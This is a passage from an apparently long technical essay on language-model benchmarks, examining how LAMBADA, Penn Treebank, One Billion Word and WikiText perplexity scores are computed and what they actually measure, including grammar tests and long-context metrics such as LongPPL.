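*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) shows how much the version of LAMBADA matters. The paper introduces T0, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on many language tasks written out as prompts. On the official text with no prompt, T0 was right 18.7 per cent of the time. A fill-in-the-blank prompt like GPT-3's raised this by 9.1 points to 27.8 per cent, and switching to OpenAI's text with the same prompt raised it by another 12.7 points to 40.5 per cent. The model T0 was built from went from 6.2 to 10.7 per cent, although that gain may combine both changes.

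Lower case probably accounts for much of the difference. Nearly half of the answers are names, and models trained on ordinary text learn to recognise names partly by their capitals. Lower case can also change how a tokeniser splits a name, so the model has to predict several rare fragments instead of one familiar token. Whatever the cause, accuracy on the official text can't be compared with accuracy on OpenAI's. Even on OpenAI's text, T0 scored far below a GPT-3 model of similar size, which reached 72.5 per cent. The paper suggests that GPT-3's exposure to the test passages may explain part of that gap.

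Using the same version doesn't guarantee the same score either. In the forum post *GPT2 Reproduce results with lm-evaluation-harness*, david5819 describes rerunning GPT-2 small on OpenAI's version of the text with the Language Model Evaluation Harness. The accuracy was 32.6 per cent, compared with OpenAI's published 45.99, and the perplexity was 40.06, compared with 35.13. The post doesn't establish the cause. OpenAI's ban on function words as answers raised the largest GPT-2's accuracy by 10.6 points, so it could explain most of the accuracy gap here, but it wouldn't by itself change the perplexity.

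Another possible cause is that OpenAI scored only the last token in 2019, not the whole last word. At least one open-source evaluation program does this. If a tokeniser splits "miscarriage" into two pieces, the program shows the model the first piece and scores only the second, which is much easier to predict. Scoring this way would make OpenAI's accuracy and perplexity both look better than the harness's. These differences are still small compared with the effect of scoring the whole passage.

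### Two measures called "LAMBADA perplexity"

OpenAI's LAMBADA perplexity covers the last word of each passage. For M passages with last words w, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{last}} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log p(w_m \mid \text{rest of passage } m)\right)$$

The diffusion papers compute perplexity the ordinary way, averaging over all the tokens in all the passages. If each passage has 75 tokens, the last word has a weight of 1/75 in that average.

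Data-loading code released for masked diffusion models downloads OpenAI's copy of the LAMBADA test set, puts a line break before each passage and straightens curly quotation marks. It then joins the passages and cuts them into windows in the usual way, without marking the last words for separate scoring. Straightening the quotation marks also makes the text slightly easier to predict, and 71 per cent of LAMBADA passages contain direct speech.

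The published numbers confirm that these are different measures. Lou and colleagues scored whole passages, and their results for GPT-2 can be compared with OpenAI's for the same two models:

| Measure | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last word (OpenAI) | 35.13 | 15.60 | 56% |
| Whole passage (Lou and colleagues) | 45.04 | 35.66 | 21% |

The small model's two scores are close enough that they could be mistaken for repeats of the same measurement, but one of the medium model's scores is more than twice the other.

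Suppose two models make identical predictions except on the last word of each 75-token passage. The first gives the correct last word a probability of 0.8 and the second gives it 0.01, so the first has nearly solved the task and the second has failed it. Their last-word perplexities are 1.25 and 100. Their whole-passage perplexities differ by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{0.8}{0.01}\right)^{1/75} = 80^{1/75} \approx 1.06$$

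If the first model scores 50 on whole passages, the second scores 53. Many other things could cause a difference of that size. For example, if each jump to an unrelated passage adds 6 nats to the loss, as in the earlier illustration, whole-passage perplexity rises by about 8 per cent, which is more than it rises when the model fails on every last word.

OpenAI's figures imply that GPT-2 medium improves on GPT-2 small by 0.81 nats on the last word, or 0.011 nats per token when spread over 75 tokens. The whole-passage scores improved by 0.23 nats per token, so the last word accounts for roughly a twentieth of the gain. The rest comes from the other words in the passages, which no filter selected for difficulty.

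Whole-passage perplexity on LAMBADA therefore mainly measures how well a model predicts short extracts from novels, with a good deal of dialogue. Perplexity on the unfiltered control passages would measure nearly the same thing. This is useful for a model trained on web pages, but it is weak evidence of whether the model can use a whole passage to predict its last word. Rout and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues describe that ability, but the figures in their tables mostly reflect the other 74 tokens. So does Sahoo and colleagues' result that a diffusion model beats an autoregressive one on LAMBADA. The two models' perplexities, 47.52 and 51.28, differ by 5.7 nats per passage, and the last word could explain that only if the autoregressive model gave it about 300 times less probability than the diffusion model did.

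Whole-passage scores also improve slowly as models get better. Turok and colleagues report LAMBADA perplexities of 32.40 for Llama 3 and 36.00 for LLaDA. These are almost certainly whole-passage scores, since the paper defines likelihood as a sum over every token. If 32.40 were a last-word perplexity, Llama 3 would be roughly level with GPT-2 small and far behind GPT-3, which reached 3.00 in 2020. As a whole-passage score, it is only a little better than GPT-2 medium's 35.66.

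The tokeniser is part of the reason. Llama 3's tokeniser has a larger vocabulary than GPT-2's. If it produces 10 per cent fewer tokens for the same text, a perplexity of 32.40 corresponds to about 23 per GPT-2 token. Fiction is also hard for any model to predict, because a character can say or do many things next and a better grasp of the story narrows the choice only at some points. LAMBADA's passages were chosen to end at such points, but whole-passage scoring averages the last word with all the others.

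Diffusion models could take the original test too, since a masked diffusion model can fill in the last word of a passage when only that word is masked. If the word is a single token, one prediction gives the model's exact probability for it, so there is no need for an upper bound on perplexity. If the word has two or three tokens, they can be filled in in only a few orders, which leaves little room for error in the bound. Turok and colleagues make the same point about multiple-choice questions, so they leave out tasks whose answers average fewer than about 18 tokens.

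## Penn Treebank and One Billion Word: news sentences and the claim to test syntax

The Penn Treebank is best known for its hand-corrected grammar trees, which play no part in the perplexity score. *Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes how the project labelled more than 4.5 million words of American English with parts of speech between 1989 and 1992. For over half of this text, the project also added trees showing how the words in each sentence group into phrases and clauses.

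Programs annotated the Penn Treebank first, and people corrected the output. Correcting part-of-speech labels took annotators 20 minutes per thousand words, less than half the time of labelling from scratch, and they disagreed less often. For the trees, a parser proposed fragments and left them unattached wherever grammar alone didn't determine where they belonged. Annotators then joined the fragments using a mouse.

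About 3 million of the labelled words came from Dow Jones news stories, and roughly a million of those were also annotated with syntax trees. The other sources included scientific abstracts, IBM manuals and chapters of Mark Twain. Language modellers use only newspaper text, in a version that Tomas Mikolov and colleagues prepared in 2010.

### What the processed file contains

Merity, Xiong and colleagues (2016), who introduced WikiText in *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models*, list Mikolov's changes. He put every word in lower case, replaced each number with N, turned line breaks into an end-of-sentence marker and removed all other punctuation. He kept the 10,000 most frequent words and replaced the rest with an unknown-word marker, which makes up 4.8 per cent of the file. The result has about 930,000 words for training, 74,000 for validation and 82,000 for testing.

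Here are two fragments from Marcus and colleagues' sample text, with the same rules applied. UNKNOWN stands for the marker that replaces rare words. The choice of which words count as rare is a guess, but the other changes follow from the rules.

| Original | Processed |
|---|---|
| to visit Mexico, a boatload of samurai warriors blown ashore 375 years ago. | to visit mexico a boatload of UNKNOWN warriors blown UNKNOWN N years ago |
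| says Kimihide Takimura, president of Mitsui group's | says UNKNOWN UNKNOWN president of mitsui group 's |

The detached 's comes from the original annotation, in which Marcus and colleagues split possessives and contractions so that each part could have its own label. This is also why "won't" appears as "wo n't".

The processed file has no trees, part-of-speech labels or commas. Marcus and colleagues note that commas often signal that a sentence is joining two phrases. Merity and colleagues object mainly to the small vocabulary, which is limited to 10,000 words. Real text has many rare words, many of them names, and predicting these matters in many applications.

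### Why models trained on web pages score badly

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 GPT-2 paper by Radford, Wu and colleagues, reports that the unknown-word marker occurs only 26 times in the 40 billion bytes of GPT-2's training text. A 1,024-token window of Penn Treebank contains about forty of these markers. The first few in each window raise perplexity sharply because the model gives them very low probability. After that, the model can infer from the context that the marker is common, and the marker may then be easier to predict than the name it replaced.

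A detokeniser can reattach the 's and replace the marker with something more familiar, such as a question mark, but it can't restore the capitals, commas or numbers. So a web-trained model has to predict business news in a format that hardly any web page uses.

Removing punctuation also raises perplexity because commas and full stops are often easy to predict. Suppose a text has an average loss of 3.5 nats per token, and one token in ten is a punctuation mark, with an average loss of 1.5. Removing the punctuation raises the average loss to 3.72 and perplexity from 33 to 41, even if the remaining words are as predictable as before.

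A model trained on the file itself has none of these problems, because it has learned the format and only has to choose among 10,000 words. Merity and colleagues' best model reached a perplexity of 70.9 after training on less than a million words. GPT-2 small, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, did only slightly better in OpenAI's evaluation, scoring 65.85. The score therefore depends in large part on familiarity with this file.

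### Larger GPT-2 models that score worse

GPT-2 large has the worst Penn Treebank score of the three sizes that Deschenaux and Gulcehre tested. In OpenAI's evaluation, however, perplexity kept falling as model size increased, reaching 35.76 for the largest model. The same reversal appears on One Billion Word, but it is milder. The table lists OpenAI's perplexity, Deschenaux and Gulcehre's perplexity, and the ratio of the second to the first.

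| Corpus | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 65.85, 129.98 (1.97) | 47.33, 116.52 (2.46) | 40.31, 139.43 (3.46) |
| One Billion Word | 75.20, 52.81 (0.70) | 55.72, 43.63 (0.78) | 44.58, 44.78 (1.00) |
| WikiText-103 | 37.50, 39.58 (1.06) | 26.37, 29.58 (1.12) | 22.05, 26.66 (1.21) |

The ratio rises with model size on all three corpora, so the problem isn't confined to Penn Treebank. Changing the unit from words to tokens would raise the ratio by 4 to 9 per cent between the small and large models, for plausible numbers of tokens per word. This could explain about half of the rise on WikiText, but very little of it on the other two. Something about the later procedure worsens the scores of larger models more, and the effect is greatest on the corpus with the strangest formatting.

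A few kinds of token may account for most of the high loss on Penn Treebank. A larger model fits ordinary text more closely, so it may give odd symbols even less probability. From medium to large, the loss rose by 0.18 nats per token on Penn Treebank but fell by 0.10 on WikiText. If the large model also improved by 0.10 on the ordinary words of Penn Treebank, and one token in ten caused the whole reversal, those tokens would have to be about 15 times less likely under the large model than under the medium one. That difference is large but possible, and unknown-word markers, Ns and sentence ends could easily make up a tenth of the file.

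This explanation works less well for One Billion Word, which has very few unknown-word markers. The large model's perplexity per token on that dataset is slightly higher than OpenAI's figure per word. It should be lower, at around 33 to 35, because the text has more tokens than words. A fault in how the large model was run would explain this result too. Deschenaux and Gulcehre don't discuss the reversal, and we would need the loss on each type of token to decide between the explanations.

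Whatever its cause, GPT-2's abnormal behaviour on Penn Treebank affects a well-known result, because the diffusion model SEDD had its clearest win over GPT-2 on that corpus. In Deschenaux and Gulcehre's figures, SEDD's perplexity on Penn Treebank falls by 25 per cent from the small to the medium size, while GPT-2's falls by only 10 per cent. On WikiText, both fall by about a quarter. Lou and colleagues' own scores show similar falls on Penn Treebank, of 24 per cent for SEDD and 11 per cent for GPT-2.

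Sahoo and colleagues' autoregressive baseline scored 82.05 on Penn Treebank, far better than GPT-2 small and also better than their diffusion model. The different split is unlikely to explain such a large gap with GPT-2 small. SEDD probably beat GPT-2 more because GPT-2 does poorly on this file than because diffusion models are better at predicting newspaper prose.

### Does lower perplexity mean better grammar?

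Rout and colleagues call Penn Treebank a test of syntactic fluency "in generated outputs", but the model generates no text in this test. *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2025 survey, describes the corpus's syntactic structures as essential for training and evaluating models, although its table lists the task as next-word prediction. *When Every Token Counts* (2024) instead chooses the corpus because its text is older than the internet, and OpenAI kept it for GPT-3 on similar grounds.

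A model needs some grammar to predict newspaper sentences well, but grammar determines only a small part of the score. For example, in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", one model might give "are" a probability of 0.20 and "is" 0.02, while another gives "are" 0.10 and "is" 0.12. Only the first model favours the correct verb, and its loss on that word is 0.69 nats lower. If a word like this occurs once every 50 tokens, the difference makes the second model's perplexity 1.4 per cent higher. Slightly better predictions of company names would cancel that out.

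Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020) directly compared models' perplexity with their scores on grammar tests in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*. The tests consist of 34 sets of sentences, typically with 20 to 30 items each. One set uses sentences such as "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home". Readers stumble at "found" because they take "kicked" for the main verb. They stumble less if "forgotten" replaces "kicked", since "forgotten" can't be the main verb. A model passes an item only if its probabilities at the critical word follow the same pattern across several versions of the sentence. Random guessing would pass about a quarter of the items.

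The group trained four kinds of neural network and, for comparison, an n-gram model on 1 to 42 million words of the Wall Street Journal from 1987 to 1989. They measured perplexity on held-out text from the same collection, so the setting resembles Penn Treebank without the mismatch in format. More training data cut the n-gram model's perplexity from 240 to 106, but its grammar score never rose appreciably above chance.

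Among the networks trained on the most data, an ordinary LSTM had a lower perplexity (57.09) than a network trained on parse trees (69.57), but the parse-tree network did clearly better on grammar. Its perplexity is approximate and may be overstated, because the calculation considers only some of the possible trees. A network with GPT-2's design did well on both measures, but it used word pieces that OpenAI had derived from a much larger corpus. When Hu and colleagues retrained it on whole words, its perplexity was still good, but its grammar score dropped sharply.

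*Structural Guidance for Transformer Language Models* (2021) removed that complication by giving every model GPT-2's tokeniser. Models trained on the same data had very similar perplexities, but their grammar scores differed widely. More data improved both measures. *Composition, Attention, or Both?* (2022) found that some models trained on trees had better perplexity than others but worse grammar scores. Both papers computed the perplexity of tree-trained models with the correct tree supplied. This makes the 2021 paper's comparison with plain models less reliable, but it doesn't affect the 2022 comparison, which includes only tree-trained models.

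BLiMP, another common grammar test, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, a 2025 paper, gives the example "Angela likes Connie" and "Angela like Connie". As *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) explains, a model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher total probability, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

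*A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 100 and 500 million parameters on 1.47 million BBC News articles. They trained some on plain text and others on the same text with its parse trees written out as extra tokens. The trees came from a parser trained on news text. The extra tokens also give a model more computation per word, so they included a control with meaningless "pause" tokens between the words. The table shows some of the results, with Hu and colleagues' test sets in the fourth column.

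| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Hu and colleagues' tests (%) | BLiMP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 100 million | 15.37 | 69.8 | 70.8 |
| Pause tokens | 100 million | 14.92 | 75.1 | 70.9 |
| Trees, ordinary attention | 100 million | 14.74 | 81.4 | 81.0 |
| Trees, attention restricted by the tree | 100 million | 16.41 | 79.2 | 83.3 |
| Plain text | 500 million | 14.03 | 80.9 | 72.3 |
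| Trees, ordinary attention | 500 million | 13.86 | 83.4 | 82.8 |

Making the plain model five times larger lowered its perplexity by 9 per cent but raised its BLiMP score by only 1.5 points. Training the small model on trees lowered its perplexity by half as much but raised its BLiMP score by 10 points. The small model with restricted attention has the worst perplexity in the table and the best BLiMP score.

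The perplexities of the tree models are approximate and probably too high, since they are calculated from at most 300 candidate trees per sentence. The plain and pause-token models don't have this problem, and their perplexity improves while their BLiMP scores barely change. On Hu and colleagues' tests, though, the larger plain model gained 11 points. So whether grammar improves with perplexity depends partly on the grammar test.

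Even a BLiMP pair doesn't fully isolate grammar. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) examine which words account for the difference in perplexity. They tested four open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on prompts built from pairs such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". On the two BLiMP tasks they used, the words that determine whether the sentence is grammatical explained at most half of the shift in perplexity. Some spillover is expected, because a wrong pronoun can also make the following words harder to predict. But these sentences differ in only one word, and in running newspaper text the share that comes from grammar must be far smaller.

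These experiments suggest that perplexity and grammar often improve together when one kind of model gets more data, but that lower perplexity does not reliably go with better grammar across models of different designs. Papers that report Penn Treebank today mostly compare different designs, so a lower score there is weak evidence of better syntax. The evidence is weaker still when the file's formatting can change the score by more than the difference between the models. Running BLiMP on the same models would test syntax more directly.

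### One Billion Word: sentences in random order

One Billion Word also consists of news, but its makers built it for language modelling and left the text in better condition. Chelba, Mikolov and colleagues (2013), most of them at Google, wanted a free corpus large enough to show whether a new method still helps when there is plenty of data. *One Billion Word Benchmark for Measuring Progress in Statistical Language Modeling* explains how they made it:

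1. They took the English training text from a 2011 machine-translation workshop and standardised its punctuation and spacing.
2. They deleted duplicate sentences, which reduced 2.9 billion words to about 0.8 billion.
3. They replaced words that occurred fewer than three times with an unknown-word marker. This left a vocabulary of 793,471.
4. They put the sentences in random order and set 1 per cent aside for development and testing.

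Only 0.28 per cent of the words in the One Billion Word test set are unknown, against 4.8 per cent in Penn Treebank. One Billion Word also keeps numbers, capitals and punctuation. It is the better of the two corpora for measuring how well a model predicts a single news sentence.

Because the sentences are in random order, the text before a sentence is almost never related to it. Chelba and colleagues say that the benchmark is not useful for models that capture long dependencies across sentences. In a normal article, the second sentence about a merger is easier to predict than the first, because the companies' names have already appeared. Shuffling the sentences removes this help. If knowing the topic would reduce the loss by one nat on each of five words in a 25-word sentence, losing that help adds an average of 0.2 nats per word and raises perplexity by 22 per cent.

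Deschenaux and colleagues nevertheless score this corpus in the usual 1,024-token windows. At 27 tokens per sentence, a full window holds about 38 unrelated sentences. The earlier sentences indicate that the text is news and that the subject keeps changing, but not what the next sentence will be about. Skill at using distant context therefore barely improves a model's score here, and may even worsen it slightly if the model predicts that the previous topic will continue.

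This probably contributed to GPT-2's poor results on One Billion Word, the only one of eight language-modelling datasets on which it didn't beat the previous record. Its largest version had a perplexity of 42.16, while the best model trained on the corpus had reached 21.8. GPT-2 small scored 75.20, worse than the 67.6 of the simplest strong baseline from 2013, an n-gram model that looks back only four words.

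Radford and colleagues attribute the gap to the size of the training portion and the shuffling of sentences. Shuffling can't explain the gap by itself, since it removes context for the specialised models too. But it prevents GPT-2 from using longer context, one of its main strengths. The models are then compared on short news sentences, and the specialised models had trained on 0.8 billion words of these.

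The age of the news also affects scores on One Billion Word. In *No News is Good News*, Ngo, Araújo and colleagues (2021) found outdated references to current events in the corpus and showed that models perform worse on it as their training text moves further from the news of 2011. They argue that news articles in general are a poor basis for measuring language modelling. The effect largely cancels out when comparing small models that all train on OpenWebText. When models train on web pages from different years, part of any difference in their scores may come from how much text about the events of 2011 each was trained on.

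## WikiText: long articles, use of context and factual knowledge

WikiText consists of whole Wikipedia articles with their sentences in the original order. The articles average about 3,600 words and contain many names, dates and places. Merity and colleagues released the corpus in 2016 as an alternative to the processed Penn Treebank, which has a small vocabulary, and One Billion Word, whose sentences are shuffled. They recommend it for work on rare words and long-range dependencies. Rout and colleagues later described it as a test of factual correctness and world knowledge. Perplexity on such articles can depend on both use of context and factual knowledge, but the experiments below suggest that each accounts for only a small part of the score.

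### Choosing and processing the articles

Wikipedia's editors label an article Good or Featured if it is well written, accurate, broad, neutral and stable. Merity and colleagues used only articles with one of these labels, 23,805 Good and 4,790 Featured. They removed sections that were mainly lists, replaced mathematical formulas with a marker and separated punctuation from words. They also changed commas and hyphens inside a word to special symbols, so "8,600" became "8 @,@ 600". Words that occurred fewer than three times became unknown-word markers.

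| | WikiText-2 | WikiText-103 |
|---|---|---|
| Training articles | 600 | 28,475 |
| Training words | 2.1 million | 103 million |
| Validation portion | 60 articles, 217,646 words | 60 articles, 217,646 words |
| Test portion | 60 articles, 245,569 words | 60 articles, 245,569 words |
| Vocabulary | 33,278 | 267,735 |
| Unknown-word markers | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The numbers in the names WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 are the sizes of their training texts in millions of words. Unlike the processed Penn Treebank, both editions keep capitals, numbers and punctuation, as well as titles and section headings.

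The UNK markers often replace names, which matters for any claim about factual knowledge. In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) quote a WikiText-2 passage about a hurricane, where Mexico issues a warning for the coast "between UNK and Manzanillo". A model that could have named the other town gets no credit for it. A raw version of each edition restores the rare words, but it still has spaces around punctuation and symbols such as "@-@", so it needs a detokeniser too.

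### One set of test articles, two scores

The matching word counts in the table confirm that WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 share their validation and test articles. A model trained on other text therefore takes the same test, on the same 60 articles, whichever edition is used.

Published scores on WikiText-2 and WikiText-103 still differ. A model trained on WikiText learns from 2 million words for WikiText-2 and 103 million for WikiText-103, so its two scores measure different things. Lou and colleagues' scores differ because they used the training portion of WikiText-2. OpenAI's scores for GPT-2 small (29.41 on WikiText-2 and 37.50 on WikiText-103) probably differ because of the unknown-word markers.

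A rough calculation shows that the markers could have an effect of that size. The two scores differ by 0.24 nats per word, and markers replace about an additional 2.2 per cent of the words in WikiText-2. To explain the whole difference, each extra marker would have to lower the loss by about 11 nats, which is the difference between predicting a word with near certainty and giving it a probability of 1 in 60,000. A rare surname that the model has to assemble from several pieces can easily add that much. Markers probably make up more than 2.6 per cent of the test articles, since some words there never occur in the training text. Each marker would then need to lower the loss by less.

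On the raw files this difference should disappear, which would explain Deschenaux and Gulcehre's identical scores.

### How far back the useful text lies

The standard test can't measure dependencies across a whole article, because a 1,024-token window holds only about a fifth of an average test article. If the windows don't overlap, the model makes half its predictions with fewer than 512 tokens of context.

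Khandelwal and colleagues studied how LSTMs use context, with one model trained on WikiText-2 and one on Penn Treebank. They altered the preceding text at test time and measured how much the loss rose. When they kept only the last 250 words on WikiText-2, perplexity rose by about 1 per cent. On Penn Treebank, keeping 150 words gave about the same increase. The models needed more context to predict rare words than common ones, and only about ten words to predict words such as "the".

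Shuffling all the words more than 50 positions back made no difference to the LSTM's performance, but replacing them with unrelated text did. The model apparently used distant words as a rough guide to the topic and ignored their order. It also copied little from distant text. For words in Penn Treebank that had last appeared more than 50 words back, deleting the earlier occurrences raised perplexity by 2 per cent, while deleting all the distant text raised it by 12 per cent.

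Copying earlier words helps more on WikiText than on Penn Treebank. When Merity and colleagues gave an LSTM a mechanism for copying any of the last 100 words, its perplexity fell by 20 per cent on WikiText-2 and 12 per cent on Penn Treebank. Khandelwal and colleagues studied a cache of the kind tested on LAMBADA. Removing it raised perplexity by 53 per cent on WikiText-2 and 28 per cent on Penn Treebank for words a model could copy only from more than 50 positions back.

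GPT-2 is a transformer, which uses a mechanism called attention to draw directly on any earlier position in its window, whereas an LSTM has to carry everything forward in a memory of fixed size. Despite this possible advantage in using distant text, *Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports much the same insensitivity to word order in transformers. Shuffling the first half of a 512-token passage from WikiText-103 barely affected predictions more than 50 tokens later.

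Altering text only at test time has a drawback, since a model may do badly because the input looks strange, even if the useful information is still there. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, avoided this by training a separate model on WikiText-103 for each alteration, always with GPT-2's design. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by about 4 per cent. To find out which features of the extra 512 tokens produced the gain, they calculated the share of it that each alteration removed:

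$$\text{share removed} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

L is the loss of a model given the extra tokens in altered form, in full, or not at all. The table gives separate results for the first 256 tokens after the altered text and for the next 256.

| Alteration of the extra 512 tokens | First 256 tokens afterwards | Next 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|
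| Shuffle all words | 41% | 84% |
| Shuffle the order of sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Keep only named entities and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Substitute earlier text from the same article | 55% | 69% |

Word order matters more here than in the LSTM experiments, and the topic alone is a poor substitute for the actual text. But models need surprisingly little grammar. For the more distant predictions, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave slightly better results than keeping every word, perhaps because removing the other words reduced overfitting.

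All these percentages are shares of a small gain. Sahoo and colleagues' diffusion model has a 27 per cent higher perplexity on WikiText than their autoregressive baseline. If the baseline gains about as much from distant text as O'Connor and Andreas's models did, being unable to use any text more than a few hundred tokens back would explain only a small part of that gap. Most of it would have to come from differences in how well the two models use nearby text, or from a loose bound on the diffusion model's perplexity.

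Longer documents and context windows made little difference for the models of 2021. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested the Routing Transformer, which can process 8,192 tokens, on PG-19, a collection of books from before 1919. The paper scored only tokens near the end of each sequence, so that every prediction could use a long context. Perplexity stopped falling once the context exceeded about 2,000 tokens, and shuffling or replacing text further back than that had no notable effect.

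Sun and colleagues also tested a version of the Routing Transformer that attends only to nearby text in each layer. Its perplexity was higher than the original model's by roughly the same amount at every context length. Most of the Routing Transformer's advantage therefore came from predicting better from nearby text, although its low perplexity on long books had suggested that it used long context well.

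A minority of tokens did benefit from more distant text. About a tenth of the scored tokens had last occurred more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and perplexity on these kept falling as the context grew to the full 8,000 tokens. In one novel, the model had to predict the "V" in "Chapter V". When Sun and colleagues changed the previous chapter heading, 2,300 tokens back, from "IV" to "V", the loss on that token rose by more than 10 nats. Averaged over a window of 8,192 tokens, an increase of 10 nats is about 0.001 nats per token, too small to notice in an ordinary perplexity score.

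### Scoring only the tokens that need distant text

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) cites three studies in which models' perplexity on long texts did not track how well they understood long inputs. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, attribute this to averaging perplexity over all the tokens in a text. They tested this on LongEval, in which a model has to retrieve a number from a long list. Perplexity on the number closely followed the model's accuracy, but perplexity on the other words of the answer, which repeat the wording of the question, did not.

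Ordinary text has no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues use a separate reference model to find the tokens that matter. It scores each token twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the last K tokens, and the difference is

$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid \text{all preceding text}) - \log P(x_i \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

A token counts as a key token if this difference exceeds 2 and its log-probability given all the preceding text is above −2. This means that the distant text makes the token at least 7.4 times as likely, and that the reference model gives it a probability of at least 13.5 per cent. The second condition removes tokens that are hard to predict even with all the preceding text. On LongEval, the two conditions distinguished answer tokens from the rest with 98.2 per cent accuracy. Fang and colleagues then compute the tested model's perplexity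 on the key tokens only, and call the result LongPPL.

They computed it on 50 long documents from GovReport, a collection of government reports, with K set to 4,096. The table shows how different measures correlated with models' scores on three tests of long-context ability. A perfect measure would have a correlation of −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
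|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL, 72-billion-parameter reference model | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |
| LongPPL, 8-billion-parameter reference model | −0.96 | −0.89 | −0.90 |

The improvement is large, though it depends somewhat on the thresholds. With a difference threshold of 1 instead of 2, the correlation with RULER weakens to −0.69. The measure also stops working if each model selects its own key tokens. A training experiment by Fang and colleagues gives some independent support. When they fine-tuned Llama 2 with extra weight on tokens that benefit from distant text, its LongEval accuracy reached 46 per cent in one setting, compared with 24 per cent with ordinary training. The gains in other settings were mostly smaller and occasionally zero.

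*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applied the same thresholds to 10,000 GovReport sequences of about 32,800 tokens each and found that only 1.42 per cent of the tokens were key tokens. If one model gave each of these tokens 7.4 times as much probability as another model did, and the two were equal on all other tokens, the first model's overall perplexity would be less than 3 per cent lower.

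With so few tokens, the measure can be unstable. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) found 3,920 key tokens in 49 of 50 documents and none in the other, so it pooled the losses instead of averaging per-document scores. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excluded texts with fewer than ten key tokens because these sometimes produced enormous values.

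LongPPL also can't be applied to the standard WikiText test. The reference model's short context, K, is 4,096 tokens, four times the usual window, so no token could qualify. One could choose a much smaller K, but *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) found no benefit from this on short texts. When it compared ways to write out reasoning with K set to 64 and 256, LongPPL had correlations of 0.60 and 0.62, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82. Those were reasoning texts rather than encyclopaedia articles, so the result may not carry over to WikiText.

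Choosing better tokens may not fully solve the problem either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) agrees that averaging hides important errors, but argues that perplexity itself tends to favour less confident models, especially on long inputs. A confident mistake can have almost no effect on the average. A token with a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8 nats, but in a text of 32,768 tokens it adds only 0.0004 nats to the average loss.

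### Recalling something from earlier in the text

A token can depend on earlier text that is only a few words away. If a passage explains that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no", a model should be able to predict "worries". Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023), in *Zoology*, call this associative recall. They found that it accounts for most of the perplexity gap between transformers and several designs that need less computation.

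These designs replace attention with gated convolutions, which combine earlier tokens according to largely fixed patterns. Arora and colleagues trained 17 models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. They then separated out the tokens that probably required recall. A token counted if it completed a two-token sequence that had already occurred in the same input but no more than 1,250 times in the training data. The frequency limit excludes phrases such as "of the", which a model can learn in training. These tokens made up 6.4 per cent of the text.

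| Model | Parameters | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens | Share of gap due to recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 125 million | 11.01 | 2.16 | 12.45 | – |
| Hyena | 158 million | 11.60 | 5.00 | 12.28 | 100% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 11.64 | 5.70 | 12.29 | 100% |
| H3 | 168 million | 12.06 | 6.75 | 12.60 | 88.4% |

Hyena's overall perplexity is about 5 per cent higher than the attention model's. Hyena is slightly better on most of the text, but its perplexity on recall tokens is more than twice as high, and these tokens explain 82 per cent of the gap on average. Making the model larger helps less than one might expect, since an attention model with 70 million parameters had a lower perplexity on recall tokens (2.41) than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion (3.43).

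The method identifies recall only roughly. It misses cases where the text refers to the same thing in different words, and a repeated pair of tokens may be predictable for reasons other than recall. It also groups recall from a few words back with recall over long distances. *Just read twice* (2024), a follow-up on recurrent models, addresses this by separately examining repeated pairs at least 1,024 tokens apart.

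The shares of 6.4 and 82 per cent apply to the Pile and may differ on WikiText, where articles often repeat the same names. The same analysis would be easy to run on WikiText, because it needs only the loss on each token and counts from the training data. It would show far more about how a new model design uses context than the single WikiText figure that papers usually report.

### Grammar, repetition and facts in one sentence

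Wikipedia's article on Super Mario Land opens with a sentence that gives the game's year, genre, publisher and console. *Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019) uses this sentence to introduce Linked WikiText-2, a version of the corpus that connects names and dates to Wikidata, a public database of facts. The table groups the sentence's words by what would most help a model predict them.

| Main source of help | Words |
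|---|---|
| Grammar and common phrasing | "is a", "developed and published by", "as a", "for their" |
| Repetition of the article's title | "Super Mario Land" |
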